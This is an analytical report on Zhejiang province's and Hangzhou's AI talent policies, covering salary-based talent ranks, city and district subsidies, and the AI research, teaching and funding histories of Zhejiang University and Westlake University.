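# Zhejiang's AI talent policies and the roles of Zhejiang University and Westlake University

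## Hangzhou's AI industry and the credit officials give its universities

Zhejiang is a coastal province of eastern China, just south of Shanghai, and Hangzhou is its capital. The provincial economy grew 5.5% in 2025 and the province accounted for 15.5% of China's exports, according to the government's plan report in 浙江日报 (2026), the newspaper *Zhejiang Daily*. Hangzhou produced 24.3% of the province's output in 2024, according to the city government's gazette, 杭州市人民政府 (2025). The e-commerce company Alibaba started there in 1999, and the city later called itself China's first city for the digital economy. Its officials now want it to be known as the country's first city for artificial intelligence too.

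Hangzhou's AI industry took in 211.6 billion yuan (about 31 billion US dollars) in the first half of 2026, 23.4% more than a year earlier, the city government reported in *Hangzhou's AI industry gains momentum* (2026). 环球网's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026) puts the figure for the whole province at about 680 billion yuan in 2025. The category is broad, and the city's examples include warehouse and factory robots with 3D vision and scanners that look for defects in electronic components. Hikvision, better known for surveillance cameras, makes the scanners.

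Hangzhou's Xihu district reported 78.47 billion yuan of AI revenue in half a year, according to the *Hangzhou Daily* article *从世界级赛场到产业沃土 西湖区凭什么吸引全球AI开发者？* (邱, 黄 and 陈, 2026). That is more than a third of the city's total, if the city and district count AI revenue the same way. Xihu's AI firms include Alibaba's cloud business, which makes the Qwen models, and the payments company Ant Group, so large, long-established firms probably account for a good share of the revenue.

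The firms that made Hangzhou famous in 2025 are younger, and the press grouped them as the Six Little Dragons. DeepSeek makes large language models, Unitree builds humanoid and four-legged robots, and DEEP Robotics builds four-legged robots for industrial work. Manycore Tech sells 3D design software, BrainCo develops brain–computer interfaces, and Game Science is the studio behind the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The group is a poor sample of the industry because it includes a games studio and leaves out Alibaba and Hikvision. Even so, most arguments about what Hangzhou did right are about these six firms.

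Two universities come up in those arguments. Zhejiang University is a large public university with roots going back to 1897. *高教动态* (2026), a newsletter from Hangzhou Normal University (杭州师范大学), reports that it has placed in the top three of the ShanghaiRanking list of Chinese universities for twelve years running, behind Tsinghua and Peking. Westlake University is a small, private, research-focused university founded in 2018.

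### Who makes talent policy

Several bodies share power over who gets support. The Organisation Department, the Communist Party body that manages officials, leads Zhejiang's high-level talent programmes. The government uses these programmes to give selected individuals or teams grants, salary support, housing or services. The provincial Party committee also has separate leading bodies for education, science and talent. They work closely enough together that a March 2026 study digest from Hangzhou's Zhejiang Gongshang University (浙江工商大学, 2026) lists the results of their meetings under a single heading, next to those of a meeting of the province's organisation department heads.

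In April 2025 Hangzhou published a draft plan for its AI industry, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）* (2025). Its chapter on incentives covers talent, computing power, model development and investment funds. The city's development and reform commission, its economic planning department, leads the work on all of these incentives, and the city and its districts split most of the cost.

Districts also write their own policies. Binjiang, the high-tech district where Hikvision has its headquarters, issued its 2025 economic policy that February, basing it on a provincial and a city document with the same title. 杭州高新开发区（滨江）'s *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）* (2025) puts the district science bureau in charge of the chapter on education, science and talent, with 1.82 billion yuan to spend. That sum covers technology transfer and support for young companies as well as recruitment, so it does not show how much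 Binjiang spends on talent alone.

A city document on football shows how Hangzhou's departments share the work of certifying talent. In April 2025 the city decided to let qualified football specialists count as high-level talent, and it gave the job to the sports bureau, the city Party committee's talent office and the human resources bureau. So the department that knows the field proposes candidates, or at least takes the lead, while the other two keep a role in certification. Hangzhou has also given some of this power to companies. Under the rule "enterprise certifies, government pays", authorised firms decide which employees count as talent and the city honours their decisions.

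### Sunshine and rain

Officials describe all this as one system. Hangzhou's outline plan for 2026–2030, part of which Hangzhou Normal University reprints, has a chapter on reforming education, science and talent together and promises a single mechanism to coordinate them. Because a university, a laboratory and a company often need the same person, the city wants researchers who hold a university post, work at a research platform and serve companies. Many academics in China are reluctant to give up the security of a permanent public post, so letting them keep it removes one reason to stay out of industry. The city also plans to let people take their projects, funds and posts with them when they move, and to have company staff teach as "industry professors" while academics serve as technology executives in firms.

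The other half of the account is government restraint. The April 2025 draft contains a slogan that Hangzhou officials like: "I provide the sunshine and rain, you do the growing." In another slogan from the draft, the government promises not to disturb firms without cause and to answer whenever they ask. On this view, the government pays for things a young company cannot easily buy, such as laboratories and cheap computing power, and leaves the choice of product to the founders.

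City spending on science and technology in Hangzhou rose from 7.49 billion yuan in 2016 to 31.16 billion a decade later, according to the city's own review, *Hangzhou advances innovation ecosystem* (2026). The number of high-tech enterprises rose from 2,324 to more than 16,000. The city now has a national laboratory, 33 national key laboratories and seven provincial ones. Researchers at Zhejiang Lab, a provincial research laboratory for computing and AI, have put more than 20 AI models into orbit on satellites. Hangzhou has also set up 43 proof-of-concept centres, which test whether a research result could become a product. They have assessed 1,443 projects and helped bring 645 of them to market, with more than 7 billion yuan of financing.

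That is a serious, sustained effort that began well before DeepSeek was known. But the figures would look the same if the firms' success partly explained the spending, since a city with thriving firms collects more tax and can spend more on science. The proof-of-concept centres may also back projects that investors would have funded anyway, in which case some of their success is a selection effect. The city provides no comparison with projects that received no help.

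In December 2025, the city Party committee resolved to make Hangzhou "China's first city for AI innovation and development" during the 2026–2030 plan. 郑 (2025), in *杭州金投：探索“人工智能创新发展第一城”的杭州路径*, attributes the decision to the committee's plenary meeting, while the city's English-language announcement, *Hangzhou seeks to become China's leading AI innovation hub* (2025), attributes it to a plenary of the municipal government. The Party version is more likely, given how such goals are normally set. Officials repeated the goal through 2026.

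In the announcement, the city also attributes its success to more than a decade of experience with the digital economy, strength in open-source models and robotics, and its own reforms in data governance and public data sharing. The announcement mentions Zhejiang University once, in the caption to a photograph of a robot dog. The *Zhejiang Daily* feature by 郑, which promotes a city-owned investment group, goes further, arguing that a region's level of innovation usually depends on its leading companies, as Shenzhen's does on Huawei.

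Some observers outside the government doubt that policy came first. *Three ways Hangzhou is reshaping its AI economy*, a commentary on the robotics law that the city legislature approved in December 2025, describes formal government support as following the market's recognition of the firms. That order is clearly right for the law, but it is too strong as a general claim, because the April 2025 draft was due to replace two city policy documents from 2023 and 2024, and the science budget had been growing for years.

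### Past credit and future tasks

Almost all the passages on Zhejiang University and Westlake in official documents give the universities something to do. These passages are easy to mistake for ones that credit the universities with something that has already happened.

Mayor Yao Gaoyuan's work report of 22 May 2025 has one part on achievements and another on plans. In the first part, Yao named all six of the Little Dragons as "phenomenal" new innovative companies that had drawn the world's attention to Hangzhou. He credited the city's results to Xi Jinping's guidance, the provincial and city leadership, the supervision of the city's congress and consultative conference, and the efforts of the people, but did not mention either university. In the second part, he promised to support Zhejiang University in becoming a world-class university and to support the development of "new research universities"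 such as Westlake.

Yao's failure to single out a university is not strong evidence of his views, because thanks of this sort follow a formula that doesn't do so. His list of the city's weaknesses is more informative. It includes the linking of education, science and talent, which he said "still needs deeper exploration". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that an integrated system had already produced the six firms. When Yao listed Hangzhou's comparative advantages in innovation, he named government, companies, talented people, society and the market. He did not list universities separately, though they presumably trained many of the talented people.

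The provincial government writes about the universities in the same way. In its 2026 work report, it pledged to support Westlake in becoming a world-class university of the new research type, as quoted in *西湖区：创新为核，构建西湖特色现代化产业集群* (丁, 谢 and 陈, 2026). A year earlier, it consulted the public on a draft of its 2025 economic policy, 浙江政务服务网's *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）* (2025). The draft called for Zhejiang University's strong disciplines to sign cooperation agreements with leading disciplines at other universities. This task is meant to raise the standard of the province's other universities and does not involve AI companies.

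Hangzhou's April 2025 draft is the document that ties the two universities most directly to AI. In Task 12, the city asks Zhejiang University, Westlake University, Zhejiang Lab and Baimahu Lab to work on frontier problems in applying AI to the life sciences, basic physics, and earth, materials and environmental science. For advances in large models, the city looks instead to "leading companies", and it wants to build an open-source community around the models of DeepSeek and Alibaba. The draft also encourages companies to set up joint institutes and training bases with local universities, but does not name the universities.

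The city released the final plan on 4 June 2025. It has 17 initiatives and 20 supporting policies, according to *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025), while the draft had 16 tasks and 18 policies. Officials evidently reworked the text, so the passage on the universities is safe to attribute only to the draft. The headline targets in Xinhua's *Hangzhou unveils plan to build AI innovation hub* (2025) were to double the city's AI computing capacity within the year, develop two world-class foundation models and bring annual revenue above 390 billion yuan.

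The outline for 2026–2030 gives the universities a larger role. The city plans to work more closely with Zhejiang University and build a belt of start-ups around it. It will support Westlake's entry to the Double First-Class list, which names the universities the central government backs for world-class status, and wants Westlake to become a model for new research universities. Both universities are to build national key laboratories. The same chapters set targets that include about 200 "top talents" by 2030 and at least 350,000 new graduates under 35 every year. The graduate target is less ambitious than it looks because, according to Yao, Hangzhou had already passed 350,000 in each of the previous five years and took in 401,000 in 2024. The count also covers graduates in every subject.

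A few passages come closer to crediting the universities for the AI industry Hangzhou already has. The April 2025 draft calls for Xihu district to use its existing strengths, including the cluster of innovative firms and institutes around Zijingang, Zhejiang University's main campus. In the feature by 丁 and colleagues, Xihu advertises "universities, high technology and high-calibre people" as its three calling cards. People from Zhejiang University, Alibaba Cloud and DEEP Robotics were on the committees of the open-source AI contest that Xihu hosted in 2026. These examples all present the university as an asset to the district, but none traces a particular company to a particular department or laboratory.

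邱 and colleagues report that Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab, said "Silicon Valley" cannot explain the "Hangzhou phenomenon". He was speaking as honorary chairman of the city's open-source AI foundation. Foreign coverage tends to favour the comparison, and CNA's *From robot dogs to AI doctors* (2026) observes that people increasingly call Hangzhou China's new Silicon Valley. The comparison matters for the universities because the usual story of Silicon Valley puts Stanford near its centre, which suggests a similar role for Zhejiang University. Wang's argument was about openness, and he did not say what part the universities had played. He held that open source used to mean sharing code and now means sharing the energy and computing power behind large models, so that developers anywhere can use AI more cheaply.

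Plans and work reports cannot show how much of Hangzhou's success is due to policy and how much to these two universities, since they mostly record what officials intend. The answer depends on what the programmes paid for, whom they chose, what the universities built, where the firms' founders and staff studied, and whether public support reached them before or after they succeeded.

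## What the provincial and city talent programmes offer

Zhejiang's most specific offer to AI researchers and engineers is in the 27 measures of the Zhejiang Provincial People's Government's *Several Measures to Support the Innovation and Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The measures took effect on 31 May 2025 and last until the end of 2027, according to GMT8 Press' *Zhejiang* (2025). By then the province wants its larger AI companies to have more than 1 trillion yuan (about 139 billion US dollars) in annual revenue. One English translation mistakenly gives the target as 100 trillion. The document is numbered 浙政发〔2025〕10号, and Wenzhou's city government cited it in August 2025 as a basis for its own AI policy.

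Articles 6 to 9, which cover talent, are less specific about money than much of the rest of the measures. They set thresholds and yearly targets but no amounts, so what a person receives depends on the programme that pays. By contrast, buyers of smart glasses can get back up to 15% of the price under the same measures, capped at 2,000 yuan, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang releases measures to support AI industry* (2025).

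### Qualifying by pay

The Organisation Department is responsible for Articles 6 and 7. Under Article 6, it simplifies the review of top AI talent, can assess candidates at any time, and can admit "special talents" without the usual centralised evaluation. The target is to bring in more than 10 top people a year. Provincial and city programmes also have a separate AI track with looser entry conditions and no cap on applications, and the province plans to support more than 300 AI specialists a year. Officials still choose among the applicants, so the lack of a cap mainly helps employers that want to nominate many people.

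Article 7 changes what counts as talent. The province wants assessors to stop relying only on papers, titles, degrees and awards. They are to look at pay, at how often other programmers cite a person's code, at standing in important open-source communities, and at experience of optimising training runs on thousands or tens of thousands of chips. Two combinations of pay and experience lead directly to a rank:

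- more than 1 million yuan a year and more than five years of research and development (R&D) make someone a provincial leading talent;
- more than 500,000 yuan a year and more than three years of R&D make someone a provincial young talent.

Applicants by this route need both sufficient pay and sufficient R&D experience. A hypothetical engineer who earns 1.1 million yuan and has six years of R&D experience would qualify as leading talent. One who earns 600,000 yuan and has four years of experience would qualify as young talent but not as leading talent. An engineer with ten years of experience who earns 450,000 yuan would qualify for neither rank, because the pay is below the lower threshold. Someone who earns 2 million yuan but has only two years of experience would also qualify for neither.

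Anyone who carries out a single commissioned project worth more than 3 million yuan can become a provincial leading talent without meeting any requirement for pay or years of experience, provided the work passes an independent check. This route suits academics because the Chinese term for such work, a "horizontal" project, usually means research that a company pays a university to do. Under Article 26, winners of high-level AI competitions can also apply for a rank.

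Code citations, open-source standing and large-scale training experience have no set thresholds. An assessor can give them weight, but they do not lead directly to a rank as a salary does. A developer who wrote a widely used open-source library and earns 300,000 yuan still has to persuade the assessor.

Pay does have advantages as a test. Officials can check a salary more easily than they can judge whether a piece of engineering matters, and the salary shows how much an employer is willing to spend on that person. A pay test can also recognise people whose best work is a company secret. Hangzhou's 2019 catalogue of high-level talent, by contrast, has five ranks, A to E. Rank A is for Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates, members of the national academies and people of similar standing, and much of rank B is for holders of national titles and prizes. An engineer who had spent five years making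 large models cheaper to train might have none of these honours.

The salary and experience requirements exclude some capable people. Founders and early employees of start-ups often take low pay and hold shares instead. University researchers are usually on public pay scales well below those of large AI companies. New graduates lack the required experience, however able they are. The salary thresholds are also the same across the province, though salaries in smaller cities tend to be lower than in Hangzhou.

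A more serious weakness is that the rule rewards people who already have well-paid jobs. Somebody who earns 1.1 million yuan at a Hangzhou company has a good reason to be there without government help. Article 7 does not require the person to be new to Zhejiang, so part of the support will probably go to people who were staying anyway. The rule also creates a selection effect, because high earners were already doing better than their colleagues before certification and will tend to keep doing so afterwards.

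### Moving between universities and firms

Under Article 8, an academic who takes a full-time job at a company, or starts one, is eligible for the same talent policies as others where the company is based. Company staff who teach as industry professors can be a graduate student's first supervisor. This is a concession by the universities, since the first supervisor normally has the main say over a student's research.

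The province had already promised changes to its talent programmes in its general economic policy for 2025, which Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site, reprinted in full. The government said it would drop the conditions on social insurance and household registration, so that a company could recruit someone who kept a formal base elsewhere. It also reserved at least half of the support in talent programmes for people who innovate in companies, start them or divide their time between employers, and required at least half of those chosen for top-talent projects to have worked in a company or in practical engineering. These quotas may matter more than Article 8, because they change who is chosen when academics and engineers compete for the same places.

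Under Article 9, the provincial education department is to lead work on an AI college and a national platform where companies and universities train people together. The article does not name a host university or set a number of students, so it is the hardest of the four commitments to hold anyone to.

### How much money there is

The province budgeted 20.27 billion yuan for education, science and talent in 2025. The reprint by Laoyaoba gives the division:

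| Purpose | Billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-level universities | 9.553 | 47% |
| Major research platforms | 5.522 | 27% |
| Original and leading research | 3.410 | 17% |
| Recruiting and training high-level talent | 1.785 | 9% |

Universities got more than five times as much money as the talent programmes. Both sums cover every subject, so neither shows how much the province spends on AI. Paying for 300 grants of 1 million yuan each would use about a sixth of the talent programmes' funding, though the province has not said that it pays that much.

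The talent line covers only part of the public spending on attracting people. The manufacturing chapter of the same policy has another 2.561 billion yuan for future industries, talent and related purposes, without a breakdown, and cities and districts add their own money. Even so, the talent line's 1.785 billion yuan is under 2% of the 104.28 billion that the province set aside for economic development in its 2025 annual plan. If Zhejiang's public money has shaped its AI workforce, it probably did so mostly through universities and laboratories.

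### Hangzhou's terms

Hangzhou's draft AI plan of April 2025 would give top AI talent the maximum financial support available for three years in a row. The city would recruit leading specialists along with their teams and a project. It would also add a separate AI track, with extra places, to its West Lake Pearl programme (西湖明珠工程). This would help AI applicants because they would compete with each other rather than with, say, cancer researchers.

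Hangzhou offered up to 600,000 yuan a year towards the pay of senior foreign experts. That subsidy alone is larger than the salary the province requires a young talent to earn. Highly qualified people returning from study abroad could get up to 5 million yuan for a venture in the city if it passed a general review. The "FIND HZ" campaign would bring overseas AI specialists to the city for study, internships and visits, presumably in the hope that some would stay.

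These amounts are confirmed only as proposals. The city's June 2025 announcement of the final plan, *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub*, gave no talent figures. Among the figures it did give, the ceiling on grants for developing models stayed at the draft's 50 million yuan, while the largest combined subsidy for computing power rose from 45% of the cost to 60%.

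The draft also extends "enterprise certifies, government pays" to fast-growing AI companies, and gives more certifying power to important AI firms and those working on national AI projects. It uses the criteria in the province's Article 7 without the salary thresholds, so a company could certify an open-source author earning 300,000 yuan, whom the provincial pay rule excludes. Companies can also assess skilled technicians themselves, up to "special-grade technician".

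A company knows its staff better than a committee does, but it also has a reason to certify them generously, because the city then helps pay to keep them. The draft sets no limit on how many people a firm can certify, and the only visible control is the choice of which firms to authorise. That choice probably favours companies that officials already know, although the clause on fast-growing firms should help some younger ones.

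Where city support overlaps with similar support from another level of government, the applicant gets only the better or larger of the two. A press report that lists every maximum would therefore overstate what one person can receive.

One clause in the draft departs from the general preference for proven people by planning an AI section in Hangzhou's talent fund that would accept "high-risk, non-consensus" projects, meaning ones on which experts disagree. Private investors are more likely to turn these down, so public money is more likely to make a difference here than when it tops up a high salary. These projects will also lose money more often, and the draft partly allows for this by proposing to protect officials who run government funds from blame for honest failures.

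### Binjiang's 5050 scheme

Districts add their own support. The best-known scheme in Binjiang, called 5050, recruits talent. In its 2025 economic policy, the district promised to pursue the scheme further and listed a 5050 talent fund among the investment funds it uses to attract and develop promising projects. The policy sets no grant amounts for the scheme.

In Binjiang district, a team that newly wins a place in the city's programme for leading innovation and entrepreneurship teams can get up to 5 million yuan. The district can also pay up to half the rent of young companies in recognised incubators for three years, and for another two years after they leave. It rents flats to talent by lottery, and it planned for six more schools and ten more kindergartens to admit the children of people who work at nearby companies.

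### New programmes in 2026

By autumn 2026 Hangzhou had begun to vary its talent policy by industry. 张 (2026) reported in *智汇杭州揽英才 2026杭州国际人才大会集聚全球AI创新力量* that the city had chosen six districts for the first round of pilots. The pilots cover aerospace information in Xihu, robots and other AI with a physical body in Binjiang, medical AI in Xiaoshan, AI applications more broadly in Yuhang, digital fashion in Linping and biomedicine in Qiantang. In March 2026 Future Sci-Tech City, a business and research zone in the west of Hangzhou, became the city's only provincial pilot for a wider reform of talent policy.

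On 29 June Hangzhou launched a three-year plan to support "one-person companies", in which a skilled founder works almost alone and uses AI to do the work of a larger staff. eHangzhou's *Hangzhou launches three-year AI entrepreneurship plan* describes its 15 measures. By 2028 the city wants 5,000 fast-growing start-ups of this kind and more than 30,000 people working in the field. Qualified founders can enter the city's high-level talent programme, which may help with one gap in the provincial pay rule. They can also get up to 1 million yuan for a project and up to 10 million yuan a year towards computing power, which suggests the city thinks very small AI companies need computing power more than cash.

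The province's most recent measures, dated 16 July 2026, cover brain–computer interfaces, BrainCo's field. The province aims to have companies lead joint work with universities and research institutes, and to raise the industry's revenue above 5 billion yuan by 2027. As with Article 8, it wants companies to have more influence over what researchers work on.

Hangzhou promoted its programmes at an international talent conference that opened on 28 September. More than 360 employers offered about 7,000 jobs, and 294 of them counted as "AI plus" businesses, according to the Hangzhou business newspaper 每日商报. That label is generous, since only about 1,000 of the jobs were in large models, algorithms, robotics and similar fields, as 张 reported. About one vacancy in seven was therefore for the kind of specialist the provincial measures target.

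The city also opened two training centres at the conference. One is a college for open-source AI in Xihu district, which brings together Hangzhou Dianzi University, the open-source community ModelScope and others. The other is a practical training base, which Zhejiang University and Westlake University set up with more than ten academic institutions and over twenty companies, including Alibaba Cloud and DEEP Robotics. Both centres fit the aims of Article 9, but it is unclear whether either is the college the province promised.

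### What the published results measure

张 reported that Hangzhou recruited 428,900 graduates under 35 in 2025, up 7% on 2024. This helps the city's labour supply, but most of these graduates would never have been candidates for a high-level talent programme. Future Sci-Tech City counts seven new leading talents of provincial rank or above each month, or about 84 a year. That figure measures high-level recruitment more directly, but it has been harder to interpret since May 2025, when people became able to gain the rank through their salary, so the count could rise without anyone moving to Hangzhou.

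The city's start-up contest has a longer record, having brought 409 projects to Hangzhou since 2015. Twelve of them, about 3%, have become "quasi-unicorns", companies on the way to a valuation of 1 billion US dollars. This rate may also reflect selection, since the organisers could choose from 2,371 entries in 2026 alone. It is more telling that the teams behind 13 of the 16 projects in that year's final said they intended to settle in Hangzhou. If many of those teams came from elsewhere, the contest may at least influence where companies set up.

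Foreign professionals seem to like Hangzhou. *Hangzhou draws global talent with its innovation ecosystem* (Wang Ziteng, 2026) describes a government survey with 6,258 responses from foreign professionals on 81 Chinese cities. Hangzhou ranked in the top 20 overall and in the top five for opportunity, livability and inclusion. The survey does not separate the effect of talent programmes from that of good jobs or pleasant surroundings. A conference guest, a chair professor at Westlake, said he was moved most by the feeling of being seen and trusted in Hangzhou, not by the city's policies.

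### Limits on movement

Hangzhou also has an interest in keeping the people it attracts. In the last chapter of the April 2025 draft, after passages on the security of data, algorithms, networks and content, the city promised to protect AI personnel and keep their movement orderly (规范人工智能人才流动秩序). It did not explain either promise. Protection might mean guarding staff against threats or attempts to get secrets from them. Keeping movement orderly might mean stopping local companies from poaching each other's engineers, or controlling who leaves for a foreign employer.

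The wording does not itself ban anyone from travelling, and it contains no penalties or permit system. But the city put the sentence with its security rules rather than its talent policies, which suggests that officials may have had more than ordinary poaching disputes in mind. The sentence also fits poorly with the province's effort to make moving easier, unless the aim is for people to move freely between employers in Zhejiang but less freely out of the province.

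Strict limits would work against the city's own recruitment. The 5 million yuan is for people who have returned from abroad, and "FIND HZ" relies on specialists who can come for a few months and leave again. A researcher comparing Hangzhou with Singapore or London would have to weigh a generous package against a rule the city had not clearly explained.

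## What Zhejiang University and Westlake University have built

Zhejiang University was working on AI long before the province's talent programmes began. The computer scientist He Zhijun founded its computer science department in 1978 and made AI its main research field. The department admitted five graduate students in AI that year, according to 人民日报's *什么？1978年，就有“人工智能专业”了？* (2026). One of them was Pan Yunhe, who later became the university's president.

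The university also promotes itself as the first in China to enroll master's students in AI. That claim appears in a paid press release, Media OutReach Newswire's *Fueling Hangzhou's Global AI Rise* (2025), and the university is its only source.

### Laboratories and their funders

Much of Zhejiang University's AI research now centers on Wu Fei, a computer scientist and dean of undergraduate studies. Wu directed the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence in 2022, according to its *Prof. WU Fei* (2022), and belonged to the computer science college at the time. By early 2026 the university had a separate College of Artificial Intelligence, and Yang Yang headed the college's AI department.

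Wu's own team dates from about 2000, when Pan and a colleague, Zhuang Yueting, began training its members. The team develops ways for AI models of different sizes to work together, for example by dividing a task between a phone and a data centre, and builds models for law, education and science. According to the university's profile, the team's funders include the national science foundation, the science ministry, the province, State Grid, Huawei, and two of Hangzhou's largest technology companies, Ant Group and Alibaba.

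Some of the benefits go outside Zhejiang. The profile lists Microsoft, ByteDance, Stability AI and Huawei, all headquartered outside Hangzhou, as users of one professor's work on multimedia. Another member of the team joined the university's research institute in Shanghai in 2021 and has taken part in AI projects worth about 100 million yuan in total.

The university has a separate Robotics Institute (浙江大学机器人研究院, 2026), which dates from 2017 and grew out of the school of mechanical engineering. Zhu Shiqiang, a former deputy Party secretary of the university, heads it. In August 2024 the institute gained a second name as a Hangzhou innovation centre for humanoid robots, with the same managers and staff. It develops robotic hands and arms, and software that helps robots understand their surroundings. One of its projects, on the theory of a "cloud brain" for robots, has funding from the national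 science foundation.

About 120 people work at the institute's site in Yuhang district, including part-time staff, postdoctoral researchers and interns. The full-time staff are 32 years old on average, and 78% of them have a master's degree or a doctorate. Only 15% studied abroad. The institute seems to train engineers whom a nearby robotics company could hire, though it does not report where people go when they leave.

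In July 2026 Zhejiang University appointed Yin Jianwei as the new dean of its computer science college. Yin promised to recruit leading researchers and move into new areas of computing, according to 科学网's *尹建伟任浙江大学计算机学院院长* (2026). That August the university opened a joint institute for digital intelligence with the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, as it announced in *ZJU and PolyU unveil Joint Research Institute for Digital Intelligence and Innovation* (2026). Both changes are too recent to have affected the companies that made Hangzhou famous.

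### Zhejiang Lab and the national plan

Zhejiang University founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017 with the provincial government and Alibaba. *New Zhejiang Lab research centers to boost AI development* (2018) describes the five AI centres the laboratory set up a year later, for robots, machine learning, chips, medical data and internet search. Pan was one of the laboratory's chief AI scientists. The laboratory is partly the university's creation, but crediting its results separately to the university, the province and Alibaba would be double counting.

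Pan was president of Zhejiang University from 1995 to 2006, and then a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering in Beijing, where he led a study of what he called "AI 2.0". The study contributed to the national AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. He went on to chair the plan's strategic advisory committee.

The plan called for universities to set up AI degrees, and Zhejiang University was among the first 35 to get approval for one. One of its best-known professors helped to shape this national policy, so the policy is hard to separate from the university's own initiative, and the university's influence on Chinese AI extends well beyond the companies in Hangzhou.

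### Teaching AI

Zhejiang University had 70,296 full-time students in August 2024, according to its own report on undergraduate teaching (浙江大学). The university's *Cracking the code* (2025) dates its undergraduate AI degree to 2019, while the paid press release gives 2018. Both dates are defensible, because the education ministry published the results of its 2018 approval round in March 2019. The university added an interdisciplinary AI degree in 2019. In 2021 it started a short "AI+X" programme with five other universities for students outside computer science. It expanded its AI intake in 2025, according to the press release, which gives no number of places. It added three more majors in 2026, as 吴 and 周 (2026) reported in *新增3个前沿专业、招生大类内专业任选……浙江大学发布2026年本科招生培养亮点*.

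Much of the recent effort has gone into teaching students who will not become AI specialists. The university set up its AI Education Research Center in March 2024, with Wu as director and Sun Lingyun as executive director. It is responsible for developing AI courses, textbooks and teaching methods for the whole university, and the plan includes at least 100 courses that combine AI with another subject, according to Peking University's *Zhejiang University's General AI Curriculum*. In September 2024 the university made an AI course compulsory, with separate versions for science and medicine, for the social sciences, and for the humanities and arts.

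In October the undergraduate school (浙江大学本科生院) named the centre one of its model teaching organisations for 2022–2024 (*关于公布浙江大学2022-2024学年示范性基层教学组织名单的通知*, 2024). The centre was seven months old, so the award is weak evidence that the teaching worked.

Zhejiang University then launched AI STEP ("Start, Train, Explore, Progress") in March 2025. The university says the project combines new textbooks, an online platform for practical exercises and language models for particular subjects. In May 2026 the project gained a building, the Future Learning Center. Students can start with AI-assisted study on the ground floor and move up through research training and competitions to the top floor, which has space for start-up teams. The university showed foreign visitors a student's strawberry-picking robot there but reported no results for the start-ups (Zhejiang University, 2026).

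Other universities were also expanding their AI teaching. In June 2025 浙江日报 praised Zhejiang University for offering separate AI courses to different groups of students, but it also described other leading universities rushing into the field. Fudan University in Shanghai planned at least 100 AI courses for 2024–25, and Beihang University in Beijing made an introduction to AI compulsory in spring 2025. Zhejiang University may teach AI better than these universities, but offering AI courses is not evidence that it does.

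The Six Little Dragons already existed by autumn 2024, so students who took the compulsory course then could not have helped to found them. Earlier teaching could have helped. When DeepSeek's founder was a student, the university offered electives in machine learning and neural networks and had a team that entered robots in football competitions.

### Helping people start companies

Zhejiang University's *From DeepSeek to DEEP Robotics* (2025) presents the university as a "startup accelerator" that combines teaching, incubation and investment. The university started what it describes as China's first university-wide entrepreneurship programme in 1999, and now has more than 100 courses in innovation and entrepreneurship. More than 80% of undergraduates take part in practical research or industry projects. All of this comes from a press release, and the 80% figure could include anything from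 a short project to a year in a laboratory. The release omits the size of the university's investment funds and the survival rate of the companies it has supported.

There are signs of a support system, however. The Robotics Institute has its research headquarters in a business park for companies run by the university's alumni, and a production site in Hangzhou's AI Town. In June 2026, 云四库, a spin-out (a company formed to commercialise university research), opened in an alumni business park. Its chairman is the literature professor Xu Yongming.

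云四库 turns classical Chinese texts into searchable maps and uses a Chinese language model to answer questions about them. For example, a user can see where the Ming dynasty playwright Tang Xianzu travelled during his life. 吴 and 陈 (2026) reported in *让古籍活起来、让知识可计算，浙大教授探索“人文+AI”产业化新路径* that the team brought together people from literature, computer science and geography. A large university can do this more easily than a small one. The company is the first spin-out from the university's humanities departments, which suggests that the university's commercial experience had been mainly in science and engineering.

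### How Westlake began

Westlake University is much newer and smaller than Zhejiang University. On 11 March 2015, seven people proposed to China's leaders that the country try out a new kind of private research university. They were the biologists Shi Yigong and Rao Yi, the physicist Pan Jianwei, the economist Qian Yingyi, the engineer Chen Shiyi, Zhang Hui, and Wang Jian of Alibaba. Wang gave Westlake a link to Hangzhou's technology industry from the start, but its scientific leadership came mostly from elsewhere. Shi, the first president, had been a professor at Princeton and a vice-president of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

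Westlake University's founders signed an agreement with Hangzhou's government in June 2015 and the next month registered a foundation to raise money. They held the opening ceremony of the Westlake Institute for Advanced Study, the university's predecessor, on 10 December 2016. The institute took its first 19 doctoral students in September 2017.

The education ministry approved Westlake University on 14 February 2018, the date given in both the university's *2025 Brochure* (2025) and a detailed report by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper, 2018). The ministry did not announce the decision until 2 April, which explains why Xinhua's *China approves establishment of Westlake University* (2018) and other reports appeared that week. Times Higher Education's *China 'trials new form of governance' with private university* (2018) instead gives March, while Caixin's *China's Westlake University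 Aims to Match Caltech* (2018) mentions a special approval in January and formal status in early April. The university opened on 20 October 2018.

### A private university with public support

Westlake planned to get most of its money from donors. Caixin reported that more than 50 donors had pledged 2.5 billion yuan by May 2018, and that 770 million had arrived by the end of 2017. The donors included Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent, and Wang Jianlin, who ran the property company Wanda. Caixin also reported that the provincial government had provided 400 million yuan and a free 42-hectare site.

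The government's cash therefore equalled about half of what donors had paid by the end of 2017, not counting the value of the land. Shi expected the university to cost 1 billion to 1.2 billion yuan a year once fully running, and the foundation wanted an endowment of 20 billion to 25 billion yuan to produce that income. The pledges came to about a tenth of that target. Most Chinese private universities rely on tuition fees, but Westlake is too small to do so.

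Other reports agree that a government paid, but they differ on which one and on how much land was provided. Times Higher Education, citing the *South China Morning Post*, attributes the 400 million yuan to Hangzhou's government. A month before its longer article, Caixin reported in *China Approves Tencent-, Wanda-Backed Private University* (2018) that Xihu district was providing 246 acres, or about 100 hectares. That is closer to the finished campus's size of about 92 hectares, so the 42 hectares may refer to the first of its two building stages. The April article also mentions an offer of 100 million yuan to each of the seven founders to launch the university, but it is unclear whether that offer included the 400 million.

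Xihu district continued to support Westlake after it opened, paying towards construction and helping staff find homes and schools for their children. In January 2020 it agreed to help build a "university city" of 15 square kilometres around Westlake, according to *New deals to accelerate development of Westlake University*. The university's Chinese brochure also lists money from talent policies as a source of income, so the university can benefit when a government supports one of its scientists through a talent programme.

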